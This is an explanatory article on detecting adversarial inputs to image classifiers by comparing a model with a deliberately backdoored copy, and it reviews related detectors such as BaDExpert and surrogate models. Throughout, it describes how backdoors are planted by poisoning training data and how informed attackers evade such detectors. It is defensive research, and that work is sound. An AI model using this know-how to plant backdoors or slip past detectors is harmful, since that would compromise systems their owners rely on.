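# Whether a backdoored copy's disagreement with the original model reveals an adversarial input

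## Adversarial inputs, planted backdoors and the two-model test

An adversarial input is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In most of the research, the input is a picture and the model is an image classifier, which assigns each picture one label from a fixed set. A backdoor is a hidden rule in such a model. Whenever a picture contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, the model returns a label that whoever planted the backdoor chose beforehand.

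Attackers normally plant backdoors, but a classifier's owner can also plant one to detect adversarial inputs. She copies the classifier, puts a backdoor in the copy, runs both models on each picture, and treats any picture they label differently as an attack. The two models should disagree mainly on inputs near the backdoor's trigger, so the method works only if attacks fall there and ordinary pictures do not.

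### Classifiers, boundaries and a panda

A digital picture is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. The classifier turns that list into a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is the label. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write this as a function F_Θ from the picture's N numbers to M class probabilities. Training adjusts the model's parameters, Θ, so that its labels match the known correct ones on the training pictures as closely as possible.

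Each picture can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the picture. The classifier divides this space into areas, each with its own label, and the surfaces between them are decision boundaries. These surfaces bend in neural networks, but in the simplest (linear) classifiers they are flat, so the area around a picture is a polyhedron (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017, *Feature Squeezing*). An ordinary decision boundary is one that a model learns from normal training data, rather than one that a planted backdoor adds.

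The best-known adversarial input comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and a classifier called GoogLeNet. For every number in the photograph they worked out whether a small increase or a small decrease would push up the classifier's error, and then shifted every number by .007 in the harmful direction. That is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and nobody can see it. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes the outcome: the clean photograph shows a panda, and the classifier labels the altered one a gibbon. In symbols the change is

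η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where x is the picture, y its correct label, J the error that training tries to reduce, θ the parameters and ε the size of the shift.

Such a faint change can be enough because many small effects add up. Suppose that a class score is a weighted sum of the n numbers in the picture, with weights of average size m. If every number shifts by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by εmn. With 100,000 numbers and a shift of .007, the score rises by 700 times the average weight, although no single number has moved noticeably. Random noise of the same size usually does little, because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. Adversarial inputs are therefore common near a picture but hard to hit by accident, which is some reason to hope that a detector could tell them from natural inputs.

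The definition of an adversarial input depends on human judgement. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) compares a machine classifier f₁ with a human annotator f₂. An altered picture x* is adversarial if f₁(x*) differs from f₁(x) while f₂(x*) equals f₂(x), and if the two pictures lie closer together than some limit in the features that the human uses. Intent also matters, because an input that nobody has altered to mislead a model is natural, however unusual it looks and even if a model gets it wrong. Attackers do not always need gradients. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, recounts a case in which people evaded a commercial detector of phishing pages by cropping, masking or blurring images. A blurred picture can thus be natural or adversarial depending on who blurred it and why, and detectors do not have access to that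 information.

### Planting a backdoor

Surveys still explain Gu and colleagues' backdoor method first. They started with a network that read handwritten digits from the MNIST data set with 99.5% accuracy. They copied a random share of the training pictures and lit one pixel, the trigger, in the bottom right corner of each copy. They then gave the altered copies a false label, added them to the training set, and retrained the network, which changed its parameters but not its design.

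Retraining of this sort pursues two aims at once. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, write them as one quantity to minimise:

ℓ(y, g(x)) + λ · ℓ(t, g(x + Δ)).

Here g is the model under training, x a clean picture with correct label y, Δ the trigger, t the planted label, and ℓ a measure of error. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean pictures, the second ties the trigger to the planted label, and λ sets the balance between them. Gu and colleagues found that stamping a larger share of the training pictures made the backdoor more reliable and the model slightly worse on clean digits, and that stamping 10% of them was enough.

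Two measures show whether a backdoor was planted successfully. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define clean accuracy as the probability that the model labels an untouched test picture correctly, and attack success rate as the probability that it gives the planted label to a test picture containing the trigger. When the defender has planted the backdoor, "trigger success rate" is a better name for the second measure. Gu and colleagues measured both on digits and American road signs. In the road-sign test, the trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and the backdoor made the model label stop signs as speed-limit signs.

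| Experiment | Clean accuracy, ordinary model | Clean accuracy, backdoored model | Triggered pictures with planted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, trigger raises each digit by one (Gu and colleagues) | 99.50% | 99.52% | 99.44% |
| Signs, yellow square (Gu and colleagues) | 90.0% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Signs, picture of a bomb (Gu and colleagues) | 90.0% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Signs, picture of a flower (Gu and colleagues) | 90.0% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
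| *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* | 92–93% | 92–93% | close to 90% |

By these numbers, a backdoor is easy to plant and lowers average accuracy only slightly. But average accuracy is a weak guide to how often two models agree on individual pictures. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on as many as 20% of pictures if they make their mistakes on different ones. In the sign experiment, with the bomb as trigger, average clean accuracy fell by about three points, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. If both models were tested on the same signs, they gave different results on at least 12 of every 100 speed-limit signs that had no sticker.

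A defender can have several reasons to plant a backdoor in her own model. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, list uses that include proving who owns a model and checking whether a company has really deleted someone's data. *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (2023) proposes a harmless backdoor that counteracts a hostile one. A planted backdoor can also help catch adversarial inputs, because the defender knows exactly where it is and how the model behaves there, unlike the classifier's many unmapped weak spots. Shan and colleagues call a backdoor with this purpose a trapdoor, since it is meant to attract attacks and make them recognisable.

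Adversarial changes differ from backdoor triggers, though, and the defence has to overcome that difference. Gao and colleagues point out that an attacker usually computes an adversarial change separately for each picture, while one trigger works on any picture. An attacker who doesn't know about the yellow square also has no reason to draw one.

### The rule

Let f be the original model, the classifier that the defender wants to protect and in which she has planted nothing. Let g be the backdoored copy, which she has made by retraining f so that it returns a chosen label whenever the trigger is present. The two-model test is then:

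> Flag the input x as adversarial if f(x) ≠ g(x). Otherwise let it pass.

The test compares labels only, so it does not matter how confident either model is.

Suppose the trigger is a yellow square and the planted label is "teapot". The original model labels an ordinary photograph of a panda correctly, and so does the copy, provided that retraining has not changed its behaviour on clean pictures. Because the two labels match, the photograph passes the test.

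Now somebody sticks the yellow square on the photograph. The original has never learned anything about yellow squares and still outputs "panda". The copy outputs "teapot", and the test flags the picture. Gu and colleagues have figures for nearly this situation, from a version of the sign experiment in which the sticker led to a random wrong label. On signs with the yellow square the ordinary model was right 82.0% of the time and the backdoored model 1.3%. The two must therefore have differed on at least four fifths of those signs. (The sticker was not quite harmless to the ordinary model either, whose accuracy without it was 90.0%.)

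When an attacker has altered the panda photograph so that f outputs "gibbon", the test's result depends on g. If the altered picture happens to trigger the backdoor planted in g, g outputs "teapot" and the test catches the attack as the defender intended. If the alteration misleads g in the same way as f, both output "gibbon" and the attack passes. Researchers call it transfer when an adversarial input made against one model also fools another. If g still outputs "panda", the test flags the picture, but the backdoor isn't the reason, because any slightly different copy might have done the same. And if the attacker instead altered the picture to make f output "teapot", the two models can agree even though the backdoor has been triggered.

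Transfer is a serious concern for a test that compares a model with its copy. Goodfellow and colleagues report that models with different designs, trained on different data, often misclassify the same adversarial input, and the backdoored copy g is far more similar to the original f than those models are to each other. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) also detects attacks by checking whether two models agree, but its second model is trained in a fundamentally different way to keep transfer low. A backdoored copy lacks that protection, so any advantage the two-model test has over comparing two similar models must come from the planted backdoor.

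No published trial seems to have tested exactly this rule, so the evidence has to come from similar methods. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes the closest one, in which a defender feeds each input to a suspect model and to a second model trained on trusted data, and flags the input if the labels differ. The comparison is the same, but here the second model is the clean one, and the defender is looking for pictures that carry a trigger planted by someone else. Xu and colleagues run a single model on the original picture and on a simplified version with fewer colours or some smoothing, and flag the picture if the two predictions differ too much. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) uses a similar idea, looking for inconsistencies between the layers of a single model.

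### Two rates and two questions

The detection rate of a test, or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags. Its false-flag rate, or false positive rate, is the share of natural inputs that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a test that flags every input detects every attack. Xu and colleagues report both. Against attackers who did not know of the defence, their combined detectors caught 98% of attacks on handwritten digits and 85% on two collections of photographs, at a false-flag rate of around 5%.

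Many detectors have a threshold that the defender can adjust to get fewer false flags, though more attacks are then missed. The two-model test as stated has no threshold because it only checks whether the two models' labels match. A defender who gets too many false flags must therefore retrain the copy or compare the models' probabilities instead of their labels.

The detection rate of a two-model test is the share of attacks that make the models disagree. Whoever handles a flagged input also needs to know what share of disagreements are attacks, which depends on the detection rate, the false-flag rate and how rare attacks are among all inputs. In the phishing case that NIST recounts, the detector had marked 4,600 inputs as uncertain and passed them to analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial inputs among them, roughly one in 46. The detector was not comparing an original model with a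 backdoored copy, and nobody claimed that every marked input was an attack, but the case shows how small the share of attacks among suspicious inputs can be.

### The four premises

Inferring an attack from the two models' disagreement depends on four premises. The first refers to the trigger region, the set of inputs on which the planted backdoor determines the copy's answer, whether or not they contain the exact trigger.

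1. Inputs in the trigger region behave distinctively, so that the defender can tell them from inputs near an ordinary decision boundary.
2. Attacks land where the two models differ.
3. Natural images do not land there.
4. An attacker who knows about the test cannot avoid those places.

The claim about trigger regions has some initial support. *Model X-ray* (2024) maps the labels that backdoored models assign across two-dimensional slices of image space, and finds that the areas belonging to clean samples shrink while those of the planted label spread. Planting a backdoor therefore changes how the model divides up image space, but this finding does not yet provide a way to tell whether a single input is adversarial.

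Shan and colleagues say their mathematical analysis does not prove that an attacker will always follow the trapdoor, so they turn to experiments. Their attackers also searched for weaknesses in the model that contained the trapdoor, but in the two-model test an attacker may work on f alone, which has no trapdoor.

The premise that natural images don't contain the trigger looks safe in the digit experiment, because Gu and colleagues checked that the bottom right corner of every clean digit is dark. Nobody can check every street in the world for yellow squares. The backdoored copy may also have changed in ways unrelated to the trigger, as the results for speed-limit signs suggest.

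Past research counts most heavily against the premise about informed attackers. NIST cites work by Carlini and Wagner that bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial inputs, and later work by Tramèr and colleagues that circumvented 13 defences with attacks designed for each. It also cites a result that detecting adversarial inputs is as hard as building a model that resists them. None of those attacks targeted a backdoored copy, but the earlier failures are a reason to doubt a defence that uses one.

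## What a disagreement between the two models can mean

A flag means that f and g gave a picture different labels. The defender would like to conclude that somebody attacked the classifier and that the attack ran into her backdoor, but the labels could differ for other reasons.

### Causes of disagreement

The planted backdoor is the cause she hopes for, with g returning the planted label, t, because the picture lies in the trigger region.

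Retraining drift can also make the models disagree. To plant the backdoor, she has to train g further, which slightly shifts its ordinary decision boundaries. A picture that falls between a boundary's old and new positions gets a different label from each model. That picture may be harmless, such as a muddy road sign that f barely classified correctly.

An attack can also make the models disagree without coming near the trigger region. The panda photograph altered to fool f may not fool g, which still outputs "panda", or it may lead g to a different wrong answer, such as "bear". The test correctly flags the picture in either case, although the backdoor didn't cause the disagreement. When g still outputs "panda", drift may have moved its border with "gibbon" slightly further out, so an attack and drift can both contribute to the same disagreement.

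If the backdoor has a single planted label, t, and g returns a different label, the trigger region did not cause the disagreement. A result of t doesn't prove that it did, since drift will sometimes move an ordinary picture into class t. The model's neuron activations are a better clue. When Shan and colleagues plant a trapdoor, they record its "signature" in these activations, and later they compare each input's activations with that record. They do this within one model rather than comparing the answers of two, but a defender could run the same check on g whenever f and g disagree. A match would be evidence that the trigger region caused the disagreement.

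### Attacks that the test misses

Let x′ be an adversarial input whose correct label is y, and suppose that it fools f. The test misses it exactly when g returns the same wrong label as f. So, among the attacks that fool f,

detection rate = 1 − P( g(x′) = f(x′) | f(x′) ≠ y ).

The test can therefore still catch an attack that fools both models, as long as they give different wrong labels. If 60 of every 100 attacks on f also fool g, but only 45 of those 60 give g the same wrong label as f, the test misses 45 and catches 55. The share of attacks it misses is the rate of transfer with the same wrong label, which is at most the overall transfer rate and may be well below it. With only two classes, the two rates are equal because each input has only one possible wrong label. Every attack on a phishing detector that transfers, for example, produces agreement and passes.

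Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models*, also detect adversarial inputs by comparing the labels of two models. They explicitly assume that an attack on the main model either leaves the second model unaffected or pushes it to a different wrong class. This is not guaranteed, especially when the second model is a copy of the first.

Failed attacks usually go undetected too, because both models still label the picture correctly. In one of Feldsar and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, comparing labels flagged only 6.69% of the attacks that had failed to fool the main model. These pictures do no direct damage, but a defender might want to know about them because they may come from somebody who is still practising.

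### Which model the attacker worked on

So far, f has answered users and g has been used only for comparison. A defender could also swap them, deploying g and using f only for comparison. The test gives the same result for a given picture either way, because f(x) ≠ g(x) is symmetric. But the choice affects which model an attacker is likely to target and whether a given picture harms anyone.

| Attacker computes the attack on | Verdict if f answers users | Verdict if g answers users |
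|---|---|---|
| f | Flagged, unless g returns the same wrong label | Flagged if g is still right, though users were safe; missed if g returns the same wrong label |
| g | Flagged if f is still right, though users were safe; missed if f returns the same wrong label | Flagged, unless f returns the same wrong label |
| f and g together | Missed, if one change gives both models the same wrong label | Missed, on the same condition |
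| An outside substitute | Flagged if it fools f alone; missed if both return the same wrong label | Flagged if it fools g alone; missed if both return the same wrong label |

In every row, an attack that pushes the models to two different wrong labels gets flagged.

The top left cell is the ordinary case. The attacker studies f, which has no backdoor, so nothing draws her towards g's trigger region. Her picture would end up there only by luck or because the trigger happens to resemble something f was already sensitive to. Hiding the backdoor better would not help. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) defines backdoors so well hidden that no efficient algorithm without the key can find an input on which the backdoored and the natural classifier differ, so an attack on f would practically never set one off.

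An attacker who works on g, by contrast, is searching a model that contains the backdoor. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks on backdoored models, starting from clean pictures, ended disproportionately often in the backdoor's target class. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports the same for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the panda attack in many small steps and keeps the total change under a limit. The bias towards the target class appeared in models that had learned the backdoor from falsely labelled training pictures, which is also how the defender would plant hers. Backdoors built by editing the parameters directly behaved differently.

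If g answers users and the attacker's search on g ends at "teapot", f will often still output "panda", in which case the test flags the picture. On this evidence, the test is more likely to catch an attack when g answers users than when f does. However, an attack that ends in class t may lie outside the trigger region, having crossed an ordinary boundary into the same class. Using g also means that users get their answers from the retrained model. In Gu and colleagues' road-sign experiment with the bomb sticker, that would have lowered accuracy on clean signs by about three points.

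An attacker who can't see inside either model can train a substitute to imitate the answers she gets, use it to compute an adversarial picture, and hope the picture also fools the real models. It may fool both, one or neither. If it fools only the model whose answer isn't returned, the test flags a picture that would have received the right answer. This is useful to a defender who wants to know about attempted attacks, but a nuisance to one who only wants to stop wrong answers.

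The row with both models is the worst for the defender, because the attacker searches directly for a change that makes the two models agree. To do this, she needs g itself or a good imitation of it.

### A control copy without the trigger

If the two-model test flagged 80% of attacks and 5% of natural images, those rates alone would not show that the planted backdoor helped, because a copy with no backdoor might have done just as well.

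An experimenter can use a control copy, g0, to separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of retraining. Like g, g0 starts from f's parameters and is retrained on the same clean pictures, with the same learning rate, number of steps and, as far as possible, random choices, but without the trigger. In the formula that Shan and colleagues use for planting the trigger, this means setting λ to zero, which removes the term tying the trigger to the planted label. The experimenter then compares f with g, and f with g0, on the same attacks and natural images.

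Suppose that disagreement between f and g0 separates attacks from natural images as well as disagreement between f and g does. The defender would still have a working detector, but it would be detecting images so close to an ordinary decision boundary that slight retraining changes their label. The trigger would contribute nothing, so she could leave it out, and there would be no benefit in keeping it secret. She would also have no particular reason to stop at one copy, or to use a copy at all, since a less similar model might disagree with f more often on attacks. A flag would no longer be evidence that an attack had activated the backdoor.

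The backdoor helps only if g catches more adversarial inputs than g0 at the same false-flag rate. Planting a backdoor may move g further from f than plain retraining moves g0, in which case g will flag more inputs of every kind. To make the false-flag rates match, the experimenter could retrain g0 for longer. She would also need several copies of each kind, because two runs of the same retraining with different random choices won't give identical models. Another useful control would be a copy trained on pictures that contain the trigger but carry their correct labels. If that copy did as well as g, exposure to yellow squares alone would explain the gain.

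There is good reason to expect g0 to be a strong competitor. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, built a detector out of randomly damaged copies of a classifier, with no backdoor anywhere. They inverted the activation of some randomly chosen neurons, kept the damaged copies that retained at least 90% of the original's accuracy, and made 500 such "mutants" for each setting. For each picture they then counted the share of mutants whose label differed from the original's:

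ς(x) = (number of mutants fᵢ with fᵢ(x) ≠ f(x)) / (number of mutants).

At the lightest setting on MNIST digits, this share averaged 1.3% for natural pictures that the original labelled correctly and between 12.1% and 50.8% for the five kinds of attack tested. At the heaviest setting on CIFAR-10, the figures were 7.3% for natural pictures and 27.6% to 56.0% for attacks.

These averages are also the expected results for a single pair of models. A defender who picked one of those CIFAR-10 mutants at random and flagged every picture on which it disagreed with the original could expect to catch between 28% and 56% of the attacks, depending on the kind, and to flag 7% of correctly labelled natural pictures. This is the two-model test with a damaged copy instead of a backdoored one. It is a mediocre detector, but Wang and colleagues improved it a great deal by comparing the original with more mutants,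 one after another, until a statistical test gave a result. Using an average of about 86 mutants per picture, they detected 90.6% of attacks on CIFAR-10.

Their explanation is that most attacks are designed to change the picture as little as possible, so they stop just past the decision boundary, and a small random shift of the boundary is often enough to put the picture back on the correct side. Retraining also shifts boundaries, but it may shift them less, or in other directions, than inverting neurons does, so the mutants are only a loose stand-in for g0. Natural pictures that the original model gets wrong are fragile in the same way. On CIFAR-10, their labels changed about as often as those of attacks.

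### BaDExpert, where agreement is the alarm

There appears to be no published experiment on exactly the two-model test, only on detectors that share some of its parts.

One of them, *BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023), looks very close but uses the opposite rule. In its setting, a defender has received a classifier, M, from somebody she doesn't trust. M may contain a hostile backdoor, and she wants to reject pictures that carry its trigger without knowing what the trigger looks like. She has no access to the original training data, only a small set of clean pictures of her own.

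She copies M and retrains the copy on her clean pictures with deliberately wrong labels. In the experiments each label moved on to the next class in the list. With a low learning rate, the copy soon forgets how to classify clean pictures but still responds to the trigger. Xie and colleagues call the result the backdoor expert, B. In its simplest form the rule is:

> Reject x if M(x) = B(x). Otherwise accept it.

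On a clean picture, the original model M is usually right and the backdoored copy B is not, so they disagree. They agree on a picture with the trigger, because both return the attacker's label.

The reversal comes from what each pair of models shares. M and B share little besides the backdoor, so they agree on triggered pictures. The original f and the backdoored copy g differ only in the backdoor, so they should disagree on triggered pictures. For the same reason, the detector in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, whose second model is clean, flags inputs on which its two models disagree.

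BaDExpert also depends on triggered pictures keeping their label as B changes. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to expect this. An adversarial change can move a picture just past the boundary between labels, but a single trigger has to move every picture across, so it usually moves them well past it. Jin and colleagues use this difference in a two-stage detector. They first alter the model slightly and suspect an adversarial input if the label changes. Then they alter it heavily, so that most clean pictures lose their labels, and suspect a trigger if the label stays the same.

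In practice B does not forget everything, so Xie and colleagues work with probabilities. They also add a third model, M′, which they make by retraining M on the clean pictures with correct labels. This tends to weaken the backdoor and leave the rest intact. If ỹ is the label that M gives to x, they reject x when

Conf_M′(ỹ | x) / Conf_B(ỹ | x) ≤ α,

where Conf is the probability that a model assigns to ỹ and α is a threshold. The ratio is low when B supports M's answer and M′ does not.

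The main measure of BaDExpert's performance is AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random triggered picture as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Over 12 kinds of backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, BaDExpert averaged 99.0%, while the four detectors it was compared with averaged between 70.2% and 83.5%. It reduced the share of triggered pictures that received the attacker's label from 97.2% to 5.1%, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points. On ImageNet, with a set of about 6,000 clean pictures, its AUROC was 99.9% or higher for every backdoor tested.

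Xie and colleagues also tried seven attacks designed to defeat this kind of defence. In the most damaging one, the attacker knew the method and computed a new trigger that would still work on M while activating B as little as possible. This lowered AUROC to 87.0%, but the new trigger was also a weaker attack, succeeding only 73.5% of the time with no defence in place.

None of these numbers apply to the two-model test, because BaDExpert is meant to detect pictures containing a trigger, made by someone who knows the trigger, while the two-model test is meant to detect adversarial inputs made by someone who probably doesn't know the trigger exists.

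M′ is more instructive because, much like g0, it is a copy retrained on clean pictures with correct labels, and disagreement with it counts as suspicious. Used alone against one of the CIFAR-10 backdoors, M′ reached an AUROC above 95% when the defender had more than 1,000 clean pictures, and fell below 90% with fewer. So retraining can produce informative disagreements even when nothing is planted in the copy. In this case, they were informative because M had a backdoor that retraining could remove. The original f has no backdoor, so g0's disagreements with f would have to come from fragile pictures.

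### Surrogates, where disagreement is the alarm

Feldsar and colleagues tested adversarial inputs, and their simplest rule is the two-model rule. The protected model is a convolutional network, the standard design for images. They run surrogates beside it, which are simpler classifiers (decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods, support vector machines and others) trained to reproduce the network's outputs. None of the surrogates contains a backdoor. The researchers hoped that changes crafted for a deep network would not affect such different models in the same way.

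They compared three ways of measuring a deviation. Prediction Deviation flags a picture if the network and the surrogate return different labels. Distance Deviation adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities and flags the picture if the total, which ranges from 0 to 2, exceeds a threshold. Confidence Drop uses only the surrogate's output and flags a picture if the surrogate's confidence in its label is low. They usually combined two or three surrogates by vote, choosing the combination on a separate set of attacked pictures.

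The attacks came from seven methods in 23 variants, with 1,000 attacked pictures for each. Some took one or many steps along the gradient. Others searched for the smallest change that works, altered only a few pixels, or applied the same change to a whole batch. All had full access to the network, but none took the surrogates into account. The table gives the share of successful attacks that each rule flagged, with the false-flag rate in brackets. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothes.

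| Rule | MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction Deviation (labels differ) | 91.4% (2.5%) | 88.9% (6.5%) | 75.5% (4.1%) |
| Distance Deviation (probabilities differ) | 92.0% (4.8%) | 97.9% (5.6%) | 87.9% (5.9%) |
| Confidence Drop (surrogate unsure) | 89.1% (4.9%) | 97.8% (5.5%) | 82.3% (7.3%) |

The surrogates, which had no backdoor, caught 91% of attacks at a false-flag rate of 2.5%, a respectable result for comparing labels alone. A backdoored copy would have to do better to justify the extra work.

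On CIFAR-10, comparing labels did far worse than its average against PGD with a medium-sized change, catching only 19.9% of successful attacks. In the other four fifths, the surrogates returned the same wrong label as the network, so the two-model test could not detect them. Distance Deviation, with a different pair of surrogates, caught all of the successful PGD attacks at this setting, so the probabilities still differed where the labels matched.

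Part of the reason may be how much the models shared. On CIFAR-10 the surrogates were too inaccurate on raw pixels, so Feldsar and colleagues fed them the activations from just before the network's last layer. An attack that corrupts those activations corrupts the input to both the surrogate and that last layer. On Fashion-MNIST, where the surrogates were accurate enough on raw pixels, comparing labels worked best with pixels and notably worse for most surrogates that used activations. The backdoored copy g has its own layers, but they start out identical to f's and retraining changes them only to a limited extent.

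Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*, make the same argument about shared structure. They object to an earlier detector that compares a network with versions of itself in which some neurons are switched off, because these versions share most of their structure and so attacks on them are similar. They instead train two networks of different designs independently and pass both sets of class probabilities to a third classifier, which learns to recognise mismatches that suggest an attack. On digits and CIFAR-10, with roughly half the images attacked, this classifier was 91% to 93% accurate at detecting gradient-based attacks. Two features of the experiment favour the detector. It was trained on examples of attacks, whereas a simple comparison of labels involves no such training. Monteiro and colleagues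 also increased the distortion only until the attacked model made its first mistake, which left little chance of fooling the other model as well.

Feldsar and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence. She has the network itself and knows which kinds of surrogate the defender uses and how the defender trained them, but she has neither the surrogates nor the original training data. She trains her own surrogates on similar pictures, then searches for a change that fools the network without triggering a detector built from them. In a test on about 100 pictures per data set, comparing labels still flagged 74.3% of her attacks on digits and 69.3% on CIFAR-10, so a quarter to a third got through. She needed an average of about 425 queries for a digit and 2,568 for a CIFAR-10 picture, compared with 51 and 174 for an attacker who ignores the defence. She would presumably have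 done better with the real surrogates, but the experiment didn't test that.

Distance Deviation, the best of the three rules against ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, did much worse against this attacker. It flagged 51.5% of her CIFAR-10 attacks and only 16.8% of her digits. The average threshold on digits was 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 2, so a picture could pass even when the two models labeled it differently, as long as their probabilities were close enough. When Feldsar and colleagues compared labels instead on the digits she had crafted against Distance Deviation, they flagged 80.2%. A defender who switches from labels to probabilities to reduce false flags may miss the same kind of attack.

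## Whether inputs near a trigger differ from inputs near an ordinary boundary

A planted backdoor improves on plain retraining only if the inputs that trigger it behave differently from fragile inputs near an ordinary decision boundary. If they do, the defender can examine a flagged image and tell that it triggered her backdoor.

### Three meanings of "near a trigger"

Suppose again that the trigger is a yellow square and the planted label, t, is "teapot". A picture is near the trigger in pixels if it looks almost the same as a picture with the square on it, for example because its square is slightly smaller or a paler yellow. A picture is near the trigger in features if it produces almost the same neuron activations inside g as pictures with the square do. A picture can also lie inside the trigger region, where the backdoor determines g's answer.

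A picture can be near in one of these ways without being near in the others. The paler square looks very much like the real trigger but may have no effect on g. A photograph of a teapot may share many activations with triggered pictures, since g gives them all the same label, but g would have labelled the photograph "teapot" even without a backdoor. A pattern that looks nothing like a yellow square may still set off the backdoor.

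The defender's premise is about the trigger region, and nearness in pixels or features is useful only as evidence that a picture lies there. In practice, we can define the region using a control copy g0, retrained like g but without the trigger. A picture x lies in the trigger region if g(x) = t and g0(x) ≠ t for most pairs of such copies, not just one.

The premise also requires triggered pictures to differ from pictures near an ordinary boundary, not just from clean pictures in general, because closeness to an ordinary boundary could also explain a flag. The difference must hold even at the edge of the trigger region, where an attacker who makes the smallest possible change will end up. Most experiments compare clean pictures with pictures that carry the complete trigger, so they provide little evidence about that edge.

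### A two-dimensional example

Two input numbers are enough to show why the position of the trigger region matters. Let x₁ stand for everything that normally separates two classes, −1 and +1, and let x₂ be the amount of yellow in one corner. The original model and the backdoored copy are

f(x) = sign(x₁)

g(x) = sign(x₁ + 4 · max(0, x₂ − τ)).

Yellow has no effect on f. In g, yellow above the threshold τ counts heavily, by a factor of 4, towards +1, the planted label. The models are otherwise identical, with no retraining drift, so they disagree only inside the trigger region, where x₁ is negative and x₂ is greater than τ − x₁/4.

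An attacker starts from the input (−1, 0), which both models correctly label −1, and wants g to answer +1. On the ordinary route she raises x₁ to just above zero, at a cost of 1. On the trigger route she adds yellow until the backdoor takes over, which happens at the line x₁ + 4x₂ = 4τ. The shortest distance from (−1, 0) to that line is

(1 + 4τ) / √17.

With τ = 2, the trigger route requires a change of about 2.18, so an attacker who wants the smallest change takes the ordinary route. Both models then output +1, and the test misses the attack. With τ = 0.2, the trigger route requires a change of only about 0.44. The attacker adds yellow, barely changes x₁, and ends up near (−0.89, 0.42). There g outputs +1 but f still outputs −1, so the test flags the input.

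The lower threshold can also flag natural inputs. With τ = 0.2, the test flags every natural input that has x₁ = −1 and x₂ above 0.45. If x₂ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, that is about 3 in a million of the natural inputs with x₁ = −1. If the standard deviation is 0.5, it is about 18% of them.

| | τ = 2 | τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the ordinary route | 1 | 1 |
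| Cost of the trigger route | 2.18 | 0.44 |
| Route of an attacker who works on g | Ordinary | Trigger |
| Natural inputs flagged at x₁ = −1, standard deviation 0.1 | Practically none | About 3 in a million |
| Natural inputs flagged at x₁ = −1, standard deviation 0.5 | About 3 in a million | About 18% |
| Attack on f that moves only x₁ | Missed | Missed |

The two routes are equally hard for the attacker when τ is about 0.78. If natural inputs have a standard deviation of 0.5 along the trigger direction, the test flags about 2% of those with x₁ = −1 at that threshold, and more at any lower one. The defender must therefore accept at least that many false flags to draw this attacker into the trigger region. With a standard deviation of 0.1, she can do it with almost no false flags. A trigger direction works well when attackers can move along it easily and natural inputs vary little along it.

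An attacker targeting f has no reason to add yellow, so both models give the same wrong answer whatever threshold the defender picks.

### Pictures with the complete trigger are hard to move

Real classifiers take thousands of numbers as input, so nobody can draw their trigger regions. Researchers instead alter an image and check whether the classifier's label for it changes.

In *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021) used 300 clean pictures to compute one faint pattern that makes a backdoored model mislabel most pictures it is added to. To detect triggered pictures, they added this pattern to every incoming picture. If the label changed, they treated the picture as clean, and if it stayed the same, they treated it as triggered. They tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered pictures from each of three data sets.

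| Data set | Triggered pictures that kept their label | Clean pictures that kept their label |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.63% | 9.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.76% | 10.18% |
| German road signs | 99.91% | 1.15% |

Small and faint triggers gave similar results. With an 80% transparent trigger, between 96.3% and 99.4% of triggered pictures kept their label. But on two of the data sets, about one clean picture in ten was just as stable, so stability alone doesn't show that a backdoor was responsible.

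Detection depends heavily on the direction of the disturbance. Xue and colleagues also tried changes computed separately for each picture, as an attacker would normally compute them. Detection then fell to as low as 91.5% with PGD, 74.4% with Carlini and Wagner's attack and 65.2% with DeepFool. The researchers argue that the shared pattern comes from clean pictures and barely touches the trigger, while a change computed for a triggered picture mostly damages the trigger, since the trigger produces the label. The settings for these attacks were probably weak, because more than half of the clean pictures kept their label in the worst case with Carlini and Wagner's attack. Stronger settings might have changed the labels of more triggered pictures too.

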